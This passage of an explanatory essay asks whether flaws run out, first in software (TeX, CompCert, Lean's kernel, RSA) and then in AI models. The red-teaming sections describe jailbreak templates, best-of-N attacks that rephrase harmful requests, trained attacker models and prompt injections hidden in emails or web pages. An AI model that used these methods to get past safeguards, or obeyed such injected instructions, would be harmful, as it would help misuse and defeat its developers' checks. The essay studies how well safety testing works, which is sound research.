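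Other new checks have had similar effects. Anthropic earlier had an AI agent write tests for general properties that a program should satisfy, and these exposed hundreds of potential bugs in the popular Python libraries NumPy, SciPy and Pandas. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes bugs that went undetected for years until Claude tried to prove security properties of the code. Even a new prompt may be enough. WorkOS's *A prompt that finds deep logic bugs* (2026) reports that a prompt the company had been refining found serious vulnerabilities that its existing tools and manual reviews had missed.

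These results make it hard to attribute a sudden rise in the number of flaws found to the model alone. If a team adopts a new model and a new oracle together, it may find hundreds of flaws that the old model could also have found with the new oracle. A fair comparison would test each model with each oracle.

Many of the newly found flaws may also be unimportant. Alperen Keles, a software-testing researcher, reported more than 500 bugs in a month while working on a tool that tests general properties. In *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?* (2026), Keles wonders whether bugs that billions of people have never run into matter much. That doubt is reasonable for ordinary bugs, but it applies less to vulnerabilities, because attackers look for inputs that ordinary users never produce.

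## Has anything ever been shown to run out of flaws?

A tester can try every input to a very small program to show that it has no flaws left. A function that takes one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs. A computer that checks a million inputs a second can compare all the function's answers with the right ones in about 72 minutes. If the function takes two such numbers, the same check takes about 585,000 years. Among larger programs, the best candidates for having run out of flaws are those backed by decades of use or a mathematical proof.

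### TeX after decades of rewards

TeX, a typesetting program, is a good candidate because it hardly changes. Donald Knuth, who wrote it, stopped adding features long ago, keeps a public log of errors and rewards people who find new ones. The log for the program's first ten years has more than 850 entries, though some of them are improvements rather than repairs. Knuth now reviews new error reports only every few years. *Úpravy TeXu v roce 2021* (Knuth, 2021) describes the latest review, which followed those of 2008 and 2014. According to the announcement on CTAN (2021), an archive of TeX software, "a few obscure bugs have been fixed."

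Reports have kept coming since. TUG, the TeX users' group, lists nearly 70 that volunteers have accepted on Knuth's behalf, though Knuth may not agree that all of them are errors. Most are about slips in Knuth's books, such as a misspelling of "Britannia". About 40 date from 2021, and each of the next three years had far fewer. Much of that drop may reflect less searching rather than fewer remaining errors, because about half of the 2021 reports came from one reader, Hu Yajie.

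Only six of the reports concern TeX's behavior rather than the wording of its messages. One dates from 2021, one from 2022, two from 2023 and two from 2024. These are too few to show a trend, but they don't suggest that the flaws have run out. Two of the six flaws can crash the program. One lets a document access an internal marker that should be off limits, and a volunteer later found that the first fix was insufficient. The other occurs when TeX loads a corrupt format file, which normally contains its prepared settings.

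People who typeset ordinary documents in TeX have probably found nearly all the flaws they would ever run into. The remaining flaws appear only with input that hardly anyone would write by accident. The corrupt file exposes a flaw only if we expect TeX to survive deliberate damage, which matters more to an attacker than to an author. TUG's list doesn't show whether a strong AI model would find more flaws in the same code.

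### What a proof of correctness covers

A proof of correctness shows that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. Another program, called a proof checker, confirms each step. If the proof is sound, the flaws it rules out don't exist, so no searcher can find them, however capable. Testing can't give this assurance unless it covers every input.

The proof covers only what the specification requires. Suppose the specification of a sorting function requires only that the output be in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. To rule that out, the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

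A proof also relies on things that nobody has proved, which Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues call the trusted computing base in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). These include the specification, the proof checker, the compiler, the operating system and the hardware. A mistake in any of them can make a verified program misbehave.

### The compiler that random tests couldn't break

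A compiler translates a program into machine code, and a mistake in the translation can introduce a flaw into a program that had none. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers with Csmith, which generates random valid C programs. They compared the results from several compilers, because these programs should behave the same way whichever compiler translates them. In three years, they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without warning.

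One of these compilers was CompCert, most of which is proved to translate programs without changing their behavior. Csmith found bugs in CompCert's unverified parts but no mistranslations by its verified core. After developers fixed those bugs, about six processor-years of testing found no mistranslations anywhere in CompCert.

On its own, that result could reflect Csmith's limits as much as CompCert's correctness. In July 2019, John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, ran a million of its tests overnight on LLVM, a widely used compiler without such a proof, and found no crashes or mistranslations either. Yet newer test generators kept finding bugs in LLVM. Regehr had earlier made a similar point about another team's method, which found more bugs than Csmith in compilers that had had several years to develop an "immunity" to Csmith.

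Csmith therefore stopped finding mistranslations in both compilers, but probably for different reasons. LLVM still had bugs that Csmith's programs triggered rarely or never. CompCert's proof also covers programs that Csmith would never generate.

### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

Fonseca and colleagues looked for flaws in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. Each keeps copies of data on several computers and is supposed to keep the copies consistent even if messages arrive late or a computer fails. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code, fuzzing the network and file system, and checking whether bugs in one system also occurred in the others.

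| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code linking the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi's server could crash when a client's request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's tools could accept an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification didn't guarantee that a duplicated request would take effect only once |
| Verified protocols | 0 | – |

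The protocols are the rules by which the computers coordinate, and are notoriously hard to get right. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in these systems and found none in the protocols. Among the known bugs in mature systems without proofs, they found many in the protocols. So the proofs seem to have removed the flaws they were meant to remove.

All 16 bugs were in places where verified code meets something else. These places typically amounted to only a few hundred lines, so they are a good target for further search. The researchers built a testing toolkit for them that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. But the study covered only three research prototypes, and it left out bugs in the operating system, the core of the verifier and the hardware.

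### AI searches of a proof checker

Proof checkers can have flaws too, and AI models have begun to find them. Lean is a programming language and proof checker that mathematicians use to confirm their results. Its kernel makes the final check on every proof. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. Lean accepted it only because of a bug in the kernel.

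De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel failed to check part of one kind of definition, which let it accept a proof of a false statement. The developers had a fix within an hour of receiving a short example. The proof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker, but only in a week-old version with an unrelated bug. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity, and found more programming mistakes.

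Ordinary proofs don't trigger these bugs. To trigger one, someone has to bypass Lean's usual front end and send a specially made definition straight to the kernel. This helps explain how the bugs could survive years of use by people trying to prove true statements.

The mistakes were in the kernel's code rather than in the mathematical theory behind it. Another version of the kernel had the same bug, and a project to prove that version correct was under way but hadn't reached the faulty part. De Moura says that completing the proof would have exposed the bug. The kernel had a precise specification, but nobody had finished proving that the code followed it.

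Paulson (2026) notes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that people have found similar bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. Paulson also doubts the value of independent checkers, and knew of no case where one had caught an error that a main kernel missed. The bugs that OpenAI's search found weaken that objection, because nanoda caught all of them. However, the AI search discovered the bugs, so it isn't clear that routine checking with nanoda would have revealed them.

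By October, Lean had a kernel, con-leche, that had itself been proved consistent. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under heavy human supervision. The proof rules out false proofs caused by programming mistakes in the kernel. Bugs could still occur in the compiler that builds con-leche or in the runtime, the supporting code it needs while running. The developers therefore added a Rust version, which uses a different compiler and runtime and is unlikely to have the same bugs.

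Such a proof does not cover the runtime, where the security company Trail of Bits had already found a bug. While trying out a new code-review method with GPT-5.6, the company discovered that Lean mishandled requests for a piece of text at an extremely large position. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) used this bug to make Lean appear to approve an absurdly short proof. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, but it was not an error in the kernel's logic.

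### Removing a whole class of flaws

Developers can also redesign a program so that a whole class of flaws cannot occur, which removes even those that nobody has found. Mozilla did this in Firefox. In JavaScript, many objects take some of their properties from a shared object called a prototype, so an attacker who alters a prototype can change how every object that depends on it behaves. Several researchers had used this to escape Firefox's sandbox. Mozilla froze the prototypes in the browser's privileged process by default, so that attackers could no longer alter them, instead of repairing each case separately.

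Mozilla later found in its logs that AI models had tried this route many times and failed. Those failed attempts are better evidence than a lack of reports, which may only mean that nobody looked. But they cover only this kind of attack, and the same Firefox search found 271 vulnerabilities in one release.

Memory-safe languages apply the same idea to memory errors. While a program runs, Java checks that it doesn't read or write outside the memory it should use. Rust's compiler also rejects many dangerous programs before they run. But such guarantees depend on the language's own tools working correctly, and Claude found a seven-year-old bug in Rust's compiler. Memory-safe languages also don't prevent most logic bugs. A memory-safe language would have directly addressed only one of the six flaws Aisle found in curl in August.

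Redesigning a program creates a new one, so the discovery curve starts again. Suppose an old program has 60 memory errors and 10 logic errors left. A rewrite in a memory-safe language might remove all 60 memory errors, copy the 10 logic errors and add 20 new ones. The new program would have 30 flaws instead of 70, but years of clean tests on the old code would provide little information about the 20 new ones. Anyone still using the old program would be exposed to all 70 flaws.

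### Small, old and still yielding

Age and small size have not been enough for cryptographic algorithms to run out of flaws. RSA, a method for encrypting and signing data, dates from the 1970s, and its definition takes only a few lines. Its security depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number, which means finding the primes that multiply to give it. A new "flaw" in such an algorithm is usually an attack that needs less computation than earlier ones, rather than a coding mistake.

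In September 2026, researchers forged a signature for a 1024-bit RSA key without recovering the secret key, according to TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026). In November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with cryptographers, had reduced the computation such attacks need. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports that two agents repeated the forgery using the equivalent of 391 years on one processor core, down from 1,380. Most of this reduction came from better code and organisation, so it is weak evidence of a new flaw.

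The agents' other results are better evidence. Signing systems usually add padding to a message, partly to stop forgeries. DeepMind's work showed that one common padding format gives no extra protection against this attack if the attacker controls at least 65 of the 128 bytes that the system signs. The attacker also needs the system to answer about four billion requests.

A second paper describes a way to factor many 1024-bit keys together with less computation. The preparation takes about as much work as breaking one key, and each key after that takes about a thirtieth of the usual work. Breaking 100 keys would therefore take little more work than breaking four separately. But nobody has implemented the method, and the estimate comes from a mathematical model. The practical danger is also limited because US standards no longer allow new signatures with 1024-bit keys. Kovacs (2026) notes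 in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

RSA isn't an isolated case. McEliece, an encryption scheme, survived nearly 50 years of attacks. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* reports that an attack from August 2026 may have reduced the computation needed to find a key to below the security threshold set by NIST, the US standards agency. That estimate is preliminary, and the researchers acknowledged help from AI with their proof. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports a new attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, though the attack doesn't threaten the full cipher.

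Careful testing doesn't guarantee that a program's flaws will run out either. SQLite, a database program, is famous for having few bugs. *Breaking the WAL* (Sverre, 2026) describes a flaw that had been in it since 2010, apparently unknown to its developers until 2026. The flaw appears only when two operations coincide very precisely. The developers never saw it happen naturally and had to add special code to trigger it.

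People also missed flaws in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks for testing AI models. Human developers screened every task in 2024 to remove faulty ones, but in February 2026 OpenAI reported that many of the tests it had audited still rejected correct solutions.

Stronger models can make such flaws easier to spot. Suppose 25 of the 500 tasks reject every correct solution. A model that solves 30% of the sound tasks fails about 358 tasks, only 7% of them because of faulty tests. A model that solves 95% of the sound tasks fails about 49, roughly half of them because of faulty tests, so someone who examines its failures will find the bad tasks much faster.

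### Which properties go with exhaustion?

Keeping an artifact unchanged stops developers from adding flaws but doesn't remove the old ones. It does give people time to find them, as happened with TeX. RSA's definition hasn't changed either, but people keep inventing new ways to attack it.

Small size helps because there is less to search. It can also make a proof feasible or, for the smallest programs, let a tester try every input. A precise specification helps by defining which behaviour is wrong, but Lean's kernel had one and still contained mistakes. RSA is small, old and precisely defined, yet nobody has proved that breaking it must be hard.

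Only a proof or a check of every input can rule out undiscovered flaws. CompCert's verified core is the strongest of these cases because it has a proof and also withstood testing that used years of processor time. Even there, the claim is only that the core translates programs correctly, and it depends on the specification and the proof tools being correct.

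## Does more red-teaming with the same method exhaust an AI model's failures?

A proof of correctness needs an exact specification, and nobody has one for the good behaviour of an AI model. Developers instead write policies in ordinary language, and red-teamers look for prompts that make the model break them. It is therefore harder to say what counts as a flaw in a model than in a program, and so harder to tell whether the flaws are running out.

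### How a model differs from a program

Unlike most programs, a language model can respond differently to the same input because it chooses its words partly at random. It might refuse a request 999 times and comply on the thousandth. Each prompt therefore has its own probability of failure, and a single refusal is little evidence of what that probability is.

Red-teaming also needs a grader, usually another AI model, to judge whether a response breaks the policy, and graders' verdicts differ widely. In *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026), one grader, Granite, flagged 4.4% of a set of responses as unsafe, while another, HarmBench, flagged 0.3% of the same set. People who checked samples without knowing the graders' verdicts judged 14% of the responses flagged by Granite and 79% of those flagged by HarmBench to be harmful. They also judged 3% of the responses that both graders had passed to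 be harmful. Almost all responses passed both graders, so if the samples were typical, most of the harmful ones did too.

It is also hard to tell when two failures have the same cause. Fixing a piece of code in a program shows which crashes that code caused, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of weights acting together. One common test set has 1,212 prompts, each putting one of 300 harmful requests into one of 91 jailbreak templates. These templates are ready-made wordings meant to get a model to do what it was trained to refuse. If a model fails on 600 of these prompts, we could count 600 flaws, at most 300 (one per request), or at most 91 (one per template).

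It isn't clear how to count a model's failures. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) estimated how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, then subtracted both effects. The remaining effects of particular template-request pairings still matched closely between models built on the same pretrained weights, but much less closely between other models. A model's weaknesses evidently include specific combinations that a list of templates or requests would miss.

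Finally, developers usually repair a model by training it further, which changes the weights and so produces a new model. To see how much of a model's record of failures carries over, Chang and colleagues took 75 small models, pretrained on 25 datasets with three random seeds each. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order, and then collected 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from each of the 150 resulting models.

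| What differed between two models | Correlation of failure rates across prompts |
|---|---|
| Order of the safety training only | 0.984 |
| Pretraining seed as well | 0.811 |
| Pretraining data as well | 0.779 |

The template that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in 67% of pairs that shared pretrained weights, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just the data. An old list of failures is therefore a good guide to a model that has been through the same safety training again, but a poorer guide to a model pretrained from scratch. These models had at most a billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, and the experiment didn't include a repair aimed at known failures.

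### What an attack success rate counts

Red-teamers usually summarise their results as an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this is normally the share of harmful requests for which an attack works, rather than the share of attacks that work, which the name suggests. They add that studies differ in how many attempts they allow for each request.

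One study compared two jailbreaking methods on Meta's Llama 2 and reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31. The researchers generated 392 responses to each request with the first method and graded the most promising one, but generated only one response per request with the second. If each response has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time. The difference in reported success rates therefore doesn't show that the first method is better, though it may be.

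Chouldechova and colleagues then sent harmful requests without any jailbreak to a smaller Llama 2 model, 50 times each, with the randomness of its responses turned up. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported a success rate of 88% on that model for the best of 17 jailbreaking methods, also with about 50 attempts, and 31% for a single attempt with the plain requests. The two studies used different graders, so the comparison is rough, but most of the best method's apparent power could have come from repetition.

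Grader errors can also create differences between models. If a model's true failure rate is *r*, the expected measured rate is

(share of real failures flagged) × r + (share of harmless responses flagged) × (1 − r)

Suppose two models both fail half the time. The grader flags 76% of the first model's failures and 16% of its harmless responses, so the measured failure rate is 46%. It flags 90% of the second model's failures and 30% of its harmless responses, so the measured rate is 60%. The second model looks clearly less safe, even though the grader is right 80% of the time on both.

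False alarms matter more as attempts increase. If a model never fails but the grader wrongly flags one response in 1,000, and these errors are independent, the measured attack success rate is 0.1% with one attempt per request, 63% with 1,000 attempts and over 99% with 5,000. A curve that climbs steadily to 100% could therefore be entirely due to grader errors.

Some of the requests are harmless too. One set of 160 "harmful" requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. The set was supposed to reflect OpenAI's policy, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of its ten requests about political activities had an answer that would clearly violate that policy.

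Even well-organised benchmarks are hard to compare over time. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The previous version had a gap of 19.8 points, but the models, requests, attacks and graders had all changed, so the smaller gap isn't evidence that models became safer. Three models gave unsafe responses less often under attack than to plain requests.

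### More attempts at the same requests

With the grader and the requests held fixed, testers can measure how the success rate grows with effort. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), by John Hughes and colleagues, did this by repeating each request many times with small random changes to the text. The success rate after *N* attempts, ASR, roughly fitted

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

where *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the model. When most requests have succeeded, −log(ASR) is close to the share that haven't. So if *b* is 0.3, each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves the share of requests that the model has always refused.

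This is much slower than we would expect from a single request. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, and 10,000 attempts are almost certain to produce one. The difference arises because some requests are far harder than others. The table compares a list where every request has a 1 in 1,000 chance with a list split into five equal groups, with chances of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and so on down to 1 in 100,000.

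| Attempts per request | Equal chances | Five groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 10 | 1% | 15% |
| 100 | 10% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 75% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 93% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% |

The curve for the mixed list starts higher because of the easy requests, then climbs about 20 points with each tenfold increase, much like a fuzzer's discovery curve.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed this explanation in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using the earlier attack data for 159 requests. The chance that a given request still hasn't succeeded falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over all requests falls more slowly because a few requests have only a tiny chance of success on each attempt.

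They also proved which distributions of difficulty produce the power law. After *N* attempts, the requests that haven't succeeded are roughly those whose chance of success per attempt is below 1/*N*. If the density of requests near a chance of *p* is proportional to p^(b−1), the share below 1/*N* is proportional to N^(−b), which is the observed law. But the success rate on Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. Every request had succeeded within the available attempts, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the rise.

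A tester can use such a law to forecast a long attack from a short one. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, make *n* attempts at each request, estimate *b* from how the successes are spread across requests, and extrapolate:

ASR(N) ≈ 1 − [1 − ASR(n)] × (n/N)^b

If 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and *b* is 0.3, the forecast is 80% after 1,000 and 90% after 10,000. Feng and colleagues tested this on 12 combinations of attack, model and grader. Forecasts for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method was off by 12.04 points, mainly because it treats a request that has failed 100 times as certain to keep failing.

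The same data show that comparing attacks at a single number of attempts isn't enough to rank them. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text were less successful on the first attempt than a specially trained attack, but more successful by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained attack. Measured success also depended on the grader. For random changes against Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate was 98% with one grader and 88% with another.

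Biroli disputes the power law. In runs of up to 10,000 attempts on 400 requests, *b* rose from about 0.1 after two attempts to above 2 after several hundred, instead of staying constant. The hardest requests were scarcer than a power law implies, so the share still unbroken fell faster and faster. Biroli instead assumes that difficulty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. When fitted to the first 100 attempts, this distribution gave predictions of the unbroken share that were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 to 1.9 for Feng and colleagues' law. The comparison covers only two small models, and most of the experiments altered the model's internal representation of the text, which an outside attacker usually can't do.

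Other researchers had reported that success speeds up again late in an attack and becomes exponential. Biroli attributes this to the length of the list. Once nearly all the requests have succeeded, the curve depends on the single hardest one, and the chance that one request has still not succeeded falls exponentially. The mixed list in the table ends the same way, with the last group succeeding between 10,000 and a million attempts.

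So repeated attempts can exhaust the list of requests a tester wrote, but a longer list would probably include some harder ones. Biroli found that the late speed-up did come later with more requests. The number of attempts needed also depends on the grader. For one AI model, the Granite grader counted even the hardest of the 400 requests as broken after roughly 100 attempts, while Biroli's model predicts that it would take about 20,000 under the stricter HarmBench grader.

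All these calculations assume that each attempt is a new try. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) warns that if neither the prompt nor the model's response varies, a thousand attempts are worth no more than one. It recommends checking how many responses are distinct.

### From a small sample to a whole deployment

A developer can test a model on only a few thousand queries before deployment, but wants to know whether any of the next million new queries will cause a serious failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) makes such forecasts even if the model hasn't failed in testing.

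They begin by estimating the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, which can be tiny. For a specific harmful sentence, they calculate it directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word. The forecast then has three steps:

1. Convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with *p*.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between them and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
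3. Extend the line to rarer queries than the test contained.

The line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of extremes such as record floods. In effect, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by the same factor, where p is the worst query's chance of causing the failure. Suppose that chance is one in a million for the worst of 100 queries and 1 in 10,000 for the worst of 1,000. Then −log₁₀ p has gone from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. The forecast is about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000.

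Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries to Claude models about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the combinations of sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about 3,000. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted all the queries instead of only the worst ten.

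In a smaller test that was closer to real misuse, Jones and colleagues sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term from the harmful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

Small risks can also add up even if no query is especially dangerous. If 500,000 queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 39%.

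The forecasts assume that later queries resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues didn't study users who put the model to new uses or attackers who learn from its refusals. Their method therefore predicts what happens when the same searcher makes more queries, and they checked it over at most a thousandfold increase. It also can't show that failures have run out, because the forecast follows an upward-sloping line that never levels off. With enough queries, the predicted chance that the worst one produces a failure always approaches certainty.

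### Do new kinds of failure run out?

A red-teamer who keeps succeeding may be finding new weaknesses or reusing the same one. The curves so far don't show which, because they count successful requests. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) comes a little closer by trying a series of strategies for each harmful goal and recording the first one that works. But it still counts a goal that only one strategy can achieve the same as a goal that ten can.

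*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) tracked the variety and success rate of an attacking model's prompts as the model adapted over successive rounds. By round 12, its prompts for the same goal were 37% to 39% less varied in each of three runs, while its success rate was still above the starting level. The attacker had shifted towards hypothetical scenarios. The true drop in variety is probably smaller, because part of it disappeared when the researchers compared prompts of equal length. They also chose when to stop by looking at the drop, which can exaggerate it.

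New kinds of attack were becoming rarer while attacks kept succeeding. This could happen even if the target had many other weaknesses, because an attacker that learns from its successes has a reason to repeat whatever works.

Red-teaming methods designed for variety can cover more kinds of test. *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) generates tests for AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email. It divides a broad risk, such as leaking private information, into specific outcomes, such as leaking a password. It then generates tests for each outcome one at a time, and each new test must differ from the earlier ones in the actions the agent would take or in the source of the danger. This covered 2 to 2.5 times as many distinct outcomes and sequences of actions as other ways of generating tests. These are kinds of test rather than confirmed failures, but they show how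 easily one method can stop producing new kinds of test while many remain untried.

In principle, testers could use the Good–Turing and Chao estimators to estimate how many kinds of failure are still unseen. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) applies Good–Turing to language models, though to explain why they make up facts. In red-teaming, it is hard to decide which failures count as the same kind. Suppose testers have collected 200 failures, each with a different wording. If they count every wording as its own kind, each kind has appeared once, and the estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is 100%. If they instead sort the failures into six broad threat categories, as *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) does to measure coverage, each category may have appeared dozens of times,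 and the estimate is zero. Both estimates are correct for their own definition of a kind, so a claim that kinds of failure have run out means little without that definition.

*ARES* (2026) reports that red-teaming succeeded 63.5% of the time before a model was repaired and 4.3% of the time afterwards. The remaining failures were often of a different kind, involving more complex reasoning or situations where it was debatable whether the model should help. *ARES* concludes that the repair removed the vast majority of discoverable vulnerabilities, but the test after the repair measured only what this red-teaming system could still find.

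Developers can usually fix a software flaw, such as a memory error, without making the program less useful. According to *ARES*, however, trying to remove a model's last few failures tends to make it refuse legitimate requests. Developers may therefore leave some known failures in place to keep the model useful.

### Can training make a behaviour impossible to prompt?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that making a behaviour rarer isn't enough to keep people from prompting it. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one that behaves badly and one that behaves well:

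P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the badly behaved source, P₋, before anyone enters a prompt. A prompt changes the weights because some text is more typical of one source than the other. By Bayes' rule, the odds of P₋ after a prompt *s* are

[α/(1 − α)] × [P₋(s)/P₊(s)]

Each sentence typical of P₋ in the prompt raises these odds. If each adds at least β to the log-odds on average, the two sources become equally likely after about log(1/α)/β sentences. With somewhat more text, the model behaves almost exactly like P₋.

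Rarity therefore gives little protection. If α is one in a billion and β is 5, about four sentences are enough to make the behaviour as likely as not. Making it another thousand times rarer adds only 1.4 sentences. Training could backfire if it lowers α but raises β, and Wolf and colleagues saw preliminary signs of this in Llama 2.

In the main experiment, they trained a copy of Llama 2 to be disagreeable, then prompted the ordinary version with sentences the copy had written. The ordinary version began to behave like the copy after roughly three sentences, about as many as the theory predicted. However, the copy was only a stand-in for the source P₋, because nobody knows how to extract P₋ from a real model.

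The proof also requires P₋ to keep behaving badly whatever the prompt, and to stay distinguishable from P₊ however long the text becomes. A behaviour can have some remaining probability without meeting these conditions. For example, a model that occasionally starts a harmful answer but always corrects itself may contain no such P₋. The theorem doesn't cover a separate filter that blocks prompts or responses, and Wolf and colleagues note that limiting prompt length could protect a model in theory.

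Even where its assumptions hold, the theorem is about whether a suitable prompt exists, while red-teaming curves measure how much effort a particular searcher needs to find one. The theorem also doesn't imply an endless supply of different failures. A model could have just three bad behaviours, with some prompt always able to trigger each one. A red-teamer could discover all three without being able to list every prompt that triggers them.

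## Do stronger attackers find failures in an AI model that weaker ones missed?

Repeated attempts show how much one attacker finds by working longer. To see what a stronger attacker adds, testers have to change the attacker and keep the target model the same. If the stronger attacker succeeds where the first one failed, the earlier failures were weak evidence that the model was safe.

### More than 600 pairs of models

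In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) compared how well 22 open-weight models could attack 29 target models, testing over 600 pairs. Most models refuse to help attack other models, so the researchers first gave the attackers a little extra training to remove their refusals. Each attacker then tried to make each target comply with 50 harmful requests, using four known attack methods and up to 25 attempts per request. For each pair, the researchers kept the result of the most successful method.

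They measured capability by each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its score. For a single target, they fitted the attack success rate, ASR, with

log[ASR/(1 − ASR)] = kδ + b

where δ is the capability gap:

δ = log[a/(1 − a)] − log[t/(1 − t)]

Here *a* and *t* are the attacker's and the target's exam scores, written as fractions. The result is an S-shaped curve. The median values across targets were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. Against a target that scores 50%, the median curve gives an attacker that scores 30% a success rate of 9%. An attacker that scores 50% succeeds 31% of the time, and one that scores 60% succeeds 48% of the time. Out of 50 requests, that is about 5, 16 and 24 successes, so at least 19 of the strongest attacker's successes would be on requests where the weakest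 attacker failed.

Better judging doesn't seem to explain this. In the main experiment, each attacker also judged how well its own attempts had worked, and more capable models were better judges. But when Panfilov and colleagues kept the same attacker but used better judges, the success rate over 25 attempts hardly changed. A better judge only helped pick out the most promising attempt.

However, every attacker had the same 25 attempts, so the curve doesn't show whether weaker ones would have caught up with more attempts. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) has some evidence that a better method helps more than extra attempts. Campaigns of 50,000 attempts with ready-made disguises for harmful requests had a success rate of at most 0.2%. A method that revised its prompts in response to the model's answers had a success rate of 5% against Claude Fable 5. Still,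 0.2% of 50,000 attempts is up to 100 successes, so the weaker method may have been inefficient without having run out of flaws to find.

### Where the curve may fail

Panfilov and colleagues used the median curve to forecast how well people will do against future models. They assumed that a human red-teamer would score 89.8% on the exam. The curve then predicts that this person would succeed on 11% of requests against a model that scores 95%, and on less than 1% against a model that scores 99%. The forecast is very sensitive to small differences at the top of the scale, since a four-point gain in the model's score cuts the predicted success rate by a factor of more than ten.

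It also goes well beyond the data. The strongest attacker scored about 62%, and every closed model from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored higher, so the experiment never tested those models against an equally capable attacker. People also learn from one attack to the next, which the four methods don't do, and Panfilov and colleagues found that stronger methods shift the curve in the attacker's favour.

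The forecast is for a fixed attacker facing ever newer targets. If the target stays fixed and attackers improve, the same curve predicts that the target will become easier to break.

Exam scores are an imperfect measure of how well a model attacks or resists attack. Four early Llama models from Meta resisted attackers with far higher scores, probably because of how Meta had trained them to refuse. And if someone can train a weak model to be a very good attacker, its exam score will underestimate what it can find. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledged this possibility, but noted that attackers trained against one target often did poorly against newer targets.

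### Training a model to attack

OpenAI has since trained such an attacker, GPT-Red, on a large scale. It mainly looks for prompt injections, instructions meant to override the ones a model should follow. Many reach the model indirectly, in an email or web page that it reads while it works. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe training the attacker by self-play, in which it learns alongside a varied group of defenders. The attacker is rewarded for causing a genuine failure, and a defender is rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing its task. When the defenders learn to resist one kind of attack, the attacker has to find another.

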